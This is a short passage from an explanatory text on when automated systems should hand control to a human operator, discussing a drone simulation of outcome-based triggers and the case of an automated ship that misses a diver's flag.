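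A simple outcome-based trigger can even do worse than no trigger. In Banik and Hovakimyan's simulation, one policy gave the human control whenever the drone was too far from its target and returned control to the automation once the drone was close. This policy scored 55.3 (lower is better), which was worse than never involving the human. They attribute the result to unnecessary switching, but this policy switched about half as often as their own, so the timing of the switches probably mattered more than the number.

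Outcome-based conditions are least suited to faults that produce no visible outcome until it is too late. An automated ship that doesn't recognize a diver's flag may hold a steady course at normal speed toward the people in the water, and nothing in its behavior would meet such a condition. The system would have to detect that it can't interpret the scene and alert the operator, but *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of uncertainty-triggered intervention as immature in robots that handle objects. Alternatively, the operator could have a written list of sights that require taking over, starting with the diver's flag, though it would help only with hazards that someone had thought to include.
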